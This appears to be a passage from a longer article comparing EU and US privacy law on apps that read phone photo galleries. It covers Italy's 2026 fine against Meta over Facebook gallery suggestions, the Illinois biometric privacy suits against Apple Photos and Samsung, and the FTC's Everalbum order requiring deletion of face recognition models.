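In July 2025, Centro Tutela Consumatori Utenti, a consumer centre in Bolzano, in northern Italy, published text it had found in the Facebook app's settings. Its *Facebook accede a foto non pubblicate* (2025) lists two options under one heading. Under the first, personalised suggestions, Facebook wrote (in translation) that it would use "basic information about your gallery", such as "the videos you have added to favourites and when the photos were taken", to suggest ready-made edits with music and effects. The second option was the browsing feature.

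The testers in MetaLeak chose which pictures to share, but in this case the company itself stated that it used metadata from pictures the user had not posted. The text does not mention locations or faces.

The centre's director, Gunde Bauhofer, objected that people have many photos they don't want to share, such as pictures of their children. The centre advised users to switch both options off and referred the matter to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante.

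### The Italian decision

The Garante opened an investigation that month and carried out its own technical analysis. Its decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2026* (2026), is addressed to Meta's Irish subsidiary. According to imgpress' *Facebook* (2026), which carries the authority's announcement in Italian, Facebook had accessed photos, videos and their metadata on Italian phones without specific consent and without properly informing users. The Garante criticised three things:

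- Facebook asked for gallery access once, for the whole app, although several features with different needs relied on it.
- Before the request, users saw only a vague notice about enabling other features, so they couldn't tell that they were also agreeing to gallery suggestions.
- The suggestions were on by default.

The Garante added that when an app has full access, neither the user nor the authority can check which information it uses. So the regulator, despite doing its own technical analysis, established what Facebook could access and that the feature used that data, but not everything Meta did with the gallery.

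Meta has 60 days to ask for consent in a separate request that explains the feature, the gallery access it involves and how to turn it off. Counting from the date of the decision, that period ends on 12 January 2027. Meta must keep the feature off by default, even for people who have already granted the permission. After the deadline, it can't activate the feature for anyone who hasn't given valid consent. Meta must also report its plans to the Garante within 30 days and the measures it has taken within 90.

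In setting the fine, the Garante considered the number of people affected, about 20 million Android users in Italy. It also considered a 2019 decision against the company and what it called poor cooperation during the investigation. The violation was continuing for people who had not updated the app or had already granted the permission. Meta's changes to the app after the complaint counted in its favour, but the Garante found them late and limited to people who installed the update. The fine is about €40 per affected person and about 0.47% of the group's worldwide revenue.

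### Meta's defence

Meta plans to appeal the fine, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Meta to appeal Italy's €805 million fine over user photos* and Chen's (2026) *Italy orders Meta to pay $887M for not obtaining specific consent*. The Milwaukee Sun reported that a spokesperson called the fine "disproportionate" and the suggestions "a simple feature" that helps people share. Meta mainly argues that the feature can't work until the user grants permission on the phone, and that the user can withdraw it in the settings at any time.

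Meta has a point about Android's photo permission, which covers access to files and has no separate switches for posting a picture and receiving suggestions. No developer could get consent for just one of these purposes through Android's dialog alone. But an app can show its own prompt before it turns a feature on, and the Garante now requires Facebook to do so.

The option to withdraw permission later is a weak safeguard. Most people surveyed by Tahaei and colleagues had never removed a permission from any app. Users who withdraw photo access to refuse Facebook's suggestions also stop the app from opening the gallery when they want to post a picture.

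### Why nothing had to leave the phone

The Garante applied Article 122 of Italy's privacy code, which puts the European Union's ePrivacy directive into Italian law. The directive, best known for cookie banners, covers any access to information stored on a user's device. The Garante treats the smartphone as part of a person's private sphere. An app therefore needs free and informed consent to read what is on it, even if the app doesn't send the data anywhere and no one suffers harm.

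This removes the usual defence that processing happens on the device. Facebook would have broken the rule even if it had made every suggestion on the phone, because reading the photos was itself the violation.

Under one of the directive's exceptions, an app doesn't need consent for access that is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. This should cover a gallery app that opens pictures to display them. The exception is much harder to apply to a social network that searches the gallery for things the user might post, since the user opened the app to read other people's posts.

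Article 122 also determined which country could act. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters normally leads. Meta argued that the case belonged to Ireland. The Garante rejected this argument because the ePrivacy rules have no such arrangement (Stan, 2026, *Italy fines Meta €805m over Facebook gallery access*). Authorities that enforce the ePrivacy Directive in other EU countries could therefore bring their own cases over the same feature.

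The decision leaves out two questions that many users would consider more important. The Garante did not examine whether Meta trained AI models on gallery pictures, which Meta denies. It also left a feature launched in 2026, which processes gallery content in Meta's cloud, for a separate inquiry. That feature raises the issue of uploading, which the Garante didn't need to address in its November decision.

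### Illinois law on face data

The most important US law on face data is the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which Illinois passed in 2008. It is powerful because it lets individuals sue companies directly.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires a company that possesses biometric data to publish a policy on how long it keeps the data and when it destroys it. A company that collects biometric data must first tell the person and get written consent. The law covers a scan of "face geometry" but excludes photographs, so an app that only reads a gallery isn't covered.

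BIPA requires consent from the person whose face it is, which makes the law very hard to satisfy for a photo library full of other people. Lena's uncle can accept an app's terms for himself, but not for Lena or the strangers behind her in the beach picture.

A court can award $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan is a separate violation, so 250 pictures of Lena could have led to $250,000 in damages at the lower rate. The state changed the law in August 2024 so that a person can recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same data by the same method. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, ruled on that change in April 2026 in a railway company's case. Mondaq's *Seventh Circuit Reins In BIPA Exposure* describes the ruling as limiting what companies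 may have to pay.

### The case against Apple Photos

The 2020 Illinois case against Apple is about the album in its Photos app that groups pictures by person. The plaintiffs claim that Photos builds faceprints of Illinois residents without their written consent, and that Apple is responsible for the faceprints even though the app computes them on users' devices. Apple answers that it "neither collects nor possesses any biometric identifiers or biometric information", and that it can't read the face data its servers hold.

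According to Rijo (2026), in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*, the two sides agree that Apple published no retention policy for faceprints and asked no Illinois user for written consent. Users also can't uninstall Photos. The case therefore depends on whether a faceprint counts as biometric data under BIPA and whether Apple has it.

Both sides asked Judge Nancy Rosenstengel to decide the case without a trial. The judge signed a 34-page order on 30 September 2026, which remained sealed until 7 October. It refused the plaintiffs' request and most of Apple's:

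| Question | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Are the cropped pictures of faces that Photos makes covered? | Apple won. The judge also dissolved one of the three groups of plaintiffs, whose claim rested only on the crops |
| Does Apple control faceprints that it syncs through its servers with end-to-end encryption? | Encryption doesn't prevent control |
| Does Apple control faceprints that stay on the device? | Left for trial |
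| Is a faceprint a scan of face geometry, and can it identify a person? | Left for trial |

The point about encryption matters most for other apps. With end-to-end encryption, only the user's devices have the key, but the judge held that Apple can still control data it can lock, move or delete, even if it cannot use that data to recognise anyone. The same argument could apply in Illinois to Ente's encrypted copying of face groups, although Ente's users have to turn face recognition on.

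The face crops were probably the easiest question, since a crop is a small photograph and BIPA excludes photographs.

It is harder to say whether a faceprint is a scan of face geometry. When lawmakers passed BIPA in 2008, they may well have pictured software that measured the distance between the eyes or the length of the nose. According to Rijo, Apple's faceprints are lists of 128 numbers. The network learned what to compute, so none of the numbers has to correspond to a distance or an angle on the face. This supports Apple's position, as does the order's finding that the detection network marks facial landmarks but does not map the face's coordinates. But the list is computed from the shape and appearance of the face and is used to tell faces apart. A reading that excluded it would leave BIPA covering only outdated technology.

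In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit refused to hear Apple's appeal against treating the claims as a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) puts Apple's possible liability at up to $32.5 billion, and *Judge greenlights multi-billion-dollar class action over Apple Photos' face recognition* (Mendes, 2026) puts it at more than $30 billion. The $32.5 billion figure would mean 6.5 million people at $5,000 each, a rate based on Apple having broken the law intentionally or recklessly, which no court has found. At the lower rate of $1,000, the same people would receive $6.5 billion.

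AppleInsider's *Apple Photos faceprint privacy lawsuit pared down a bit, will continue* (2026) still gave the $32.5 billion figure after the judge removed one group of plaintiffs.

### Samsung's gallery

Samsung won a lawsuit over nearly the same technology. Its Gallery app comes preinstalled on its phones, scans each saved picture for faces and makes a template of every face it finds, according to the appeals court's opinion on FindLaw.

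Judge Lindsay Jenkins dismissed the case against Samsung in July 2024 because the app could recognise faces but not identify individuals, and because the plaintiffs had not shown that Samsung itself possessed the data or had access to it (Bloomberg Law, *Samsung Avoids BIPA Suit Over Photo Gallery Facial Recognition*, 2024).

The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026), the court held that a company doesn't possess or collect biometric data merely by supplying software that creates the data on a user's own device. The firm notes that the decision goes against a trend of reading BIPA broadly.

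The appeals court's rulings bind the judge in Apple's case, but that case continues. Samsung's case ended because of what the complaint failed to allege, before either side had to produce evidence, while Apple's has gone through expert reports and testimony. Apple also passes face data through its own servers when syncing, whereas the Samsung plaintiffs complained about templates that stayed on the phone. The Samsung decision should help Apple with the faceprints that never leave a device, but the judge still wants a trial on whether Apple controls them.

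Judge Jenkins' first reason was that recognising a face differs from identifying a person. This matches the technical difference between clustering and identification, but that difference disappears once a user names a group of faces, and naming does not change the templates.

Courts have let cases go further over virtual try-on tools, which use the camera picture to show how make-up or glasses would look on the user. The Seventh Circuit appeals court ruled that people in Illinois who had used Amazon's tool since September 2016 could sue together, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class* (2025). It did not decide whether Amazon had broken the law. In July 2026 the same court revived a case against the eyewear company Gunnar Optiks, as the plaintiffs' lawyers report in DiCello Levitt's *Seventh Circuit Revives Illinois Biometric Privacy Class Action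 Against Gunnar Optiks* (2026). In both cases, the plaintiffs allege that the company itself collected the face data, which the Samsung plaintiffs failed to show.

### Everalbum and the deletion of models

The clearest official finding of misuse of a photo library concerns Ever, an app made by the California company Everalbum. Ever uploaded people's photos and stored them in the cloud. In 2017 it added a feature called Friends, which grouped the photos by face and let users name the people.

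The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, accused Everalbum in January 2021 of misleading its users. The company had told them it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but it gave that choice only to people in three US states, including Illinois, and in the EU. Everyone else was unable to switch face recognition off until April 2019.

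The FTC also found that Everalbum had taken millions of face images from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to develop its own face recognition technology. Everalbum sold the resulting service to business customers under the name Paravision. The FTC did not allege that those customers received the users' pictures. Everalbum also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but until at least October 2019 it kept them.

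Nobody could have discovered this by inspecting the app, because a backup service has to upload photos and the company did the training on its own computers.

The FTC's settlement with Everalbum, made final in May 2021, imposed no fine. The company had to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, all face embeddings made without users' express consent, and every model and algorithm it had developed with users' photos. It also had to get express consent before using people's face data in this way again.

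Deleting the models took away what Everalbum had gained from the photos. If it had deleted only the photos, it could have kept selling a network trained on them. The remedy has limits, since a company can keep its engineers and code and train a replacement on other pictures.

The FTC had used the remedy once before, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica in 2019, and has used it several times since. In 2022 it made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms built with data that a diet app had collected from children. In 2023 it required the doorbell maker Ring to delete models derived from customers' videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully. Later that year it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, because its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The FTC also required Rite Aid to delete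 the images and any models developed from them.

Companies that computed face data on their own servers have also paid large sums under state laws. Facebook settled an Illinois class action over its photo-tagging suggestions for $650 million, and a judge approved the settlement in 2021. Google settled another over face grouping in Google Photos for $100 million in 2022. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion under the state's biometric law. Because these companies held the data themselves, they couldn't use the argument that worked for Samsung.

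### Reading, computing and uploading under the two systems

European and US rules differ most on what happens before anything leaves the phone:

| What the app does | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reads photos or their metadata | Needs consent unless the access is strictly necessary for a service the user asked for | No general federal consent rule. The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair conduct. BIPA doesn't cover photographs |
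| Computes face embeddings on the phone | The same consent rule applies to reading the photos. The GDPR's stricter rules for biometric data may also apply | In Illinois, supplying the software is not enough to make a company liable. Apple's trial will test how far that goes |
| Uploads the embeddings | The GDPR applies. Identifying people by their faces normally requires their explicit consent | In Illinois, the company needs written consent and a retention policy. One court has held that encryption doesn't remove control |

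The least settled question is how the GDPR treats unnamed face groups on a phone. The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data processed to identify someone uniquely, but it doesn't treat every photograph as biometric, and unnamed groups are a borderline case. It also exempts what people do with data for purely personal purposes, which probably covers someone who turns on face grouping for a family album. A developer who scans the album without asking would have trouble relying on that exemption, because the scan serves the developer's purposes, and would still need consent under the ePrivacy rules to read the photos.

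Suppose an app with full access secretly groups the 15,000 faces on the phone of Lena's uncle. If he lives in Bolzano, the app has already broken the Italian rule by reading his gallery for a purpose he never agreed to, even if the groups stay on the phone. If he lives in Chicago, the Samsung decision probably protects the developer from a BIPA claim by Lena while the groups stay on the phone. The FTC could still act if the developer had told him something false or the scan counted as unfair. If the app uploads an embedding for each person, the developer would need Lena's consent in both places, even if her uncle took the picture and she has never seen it.
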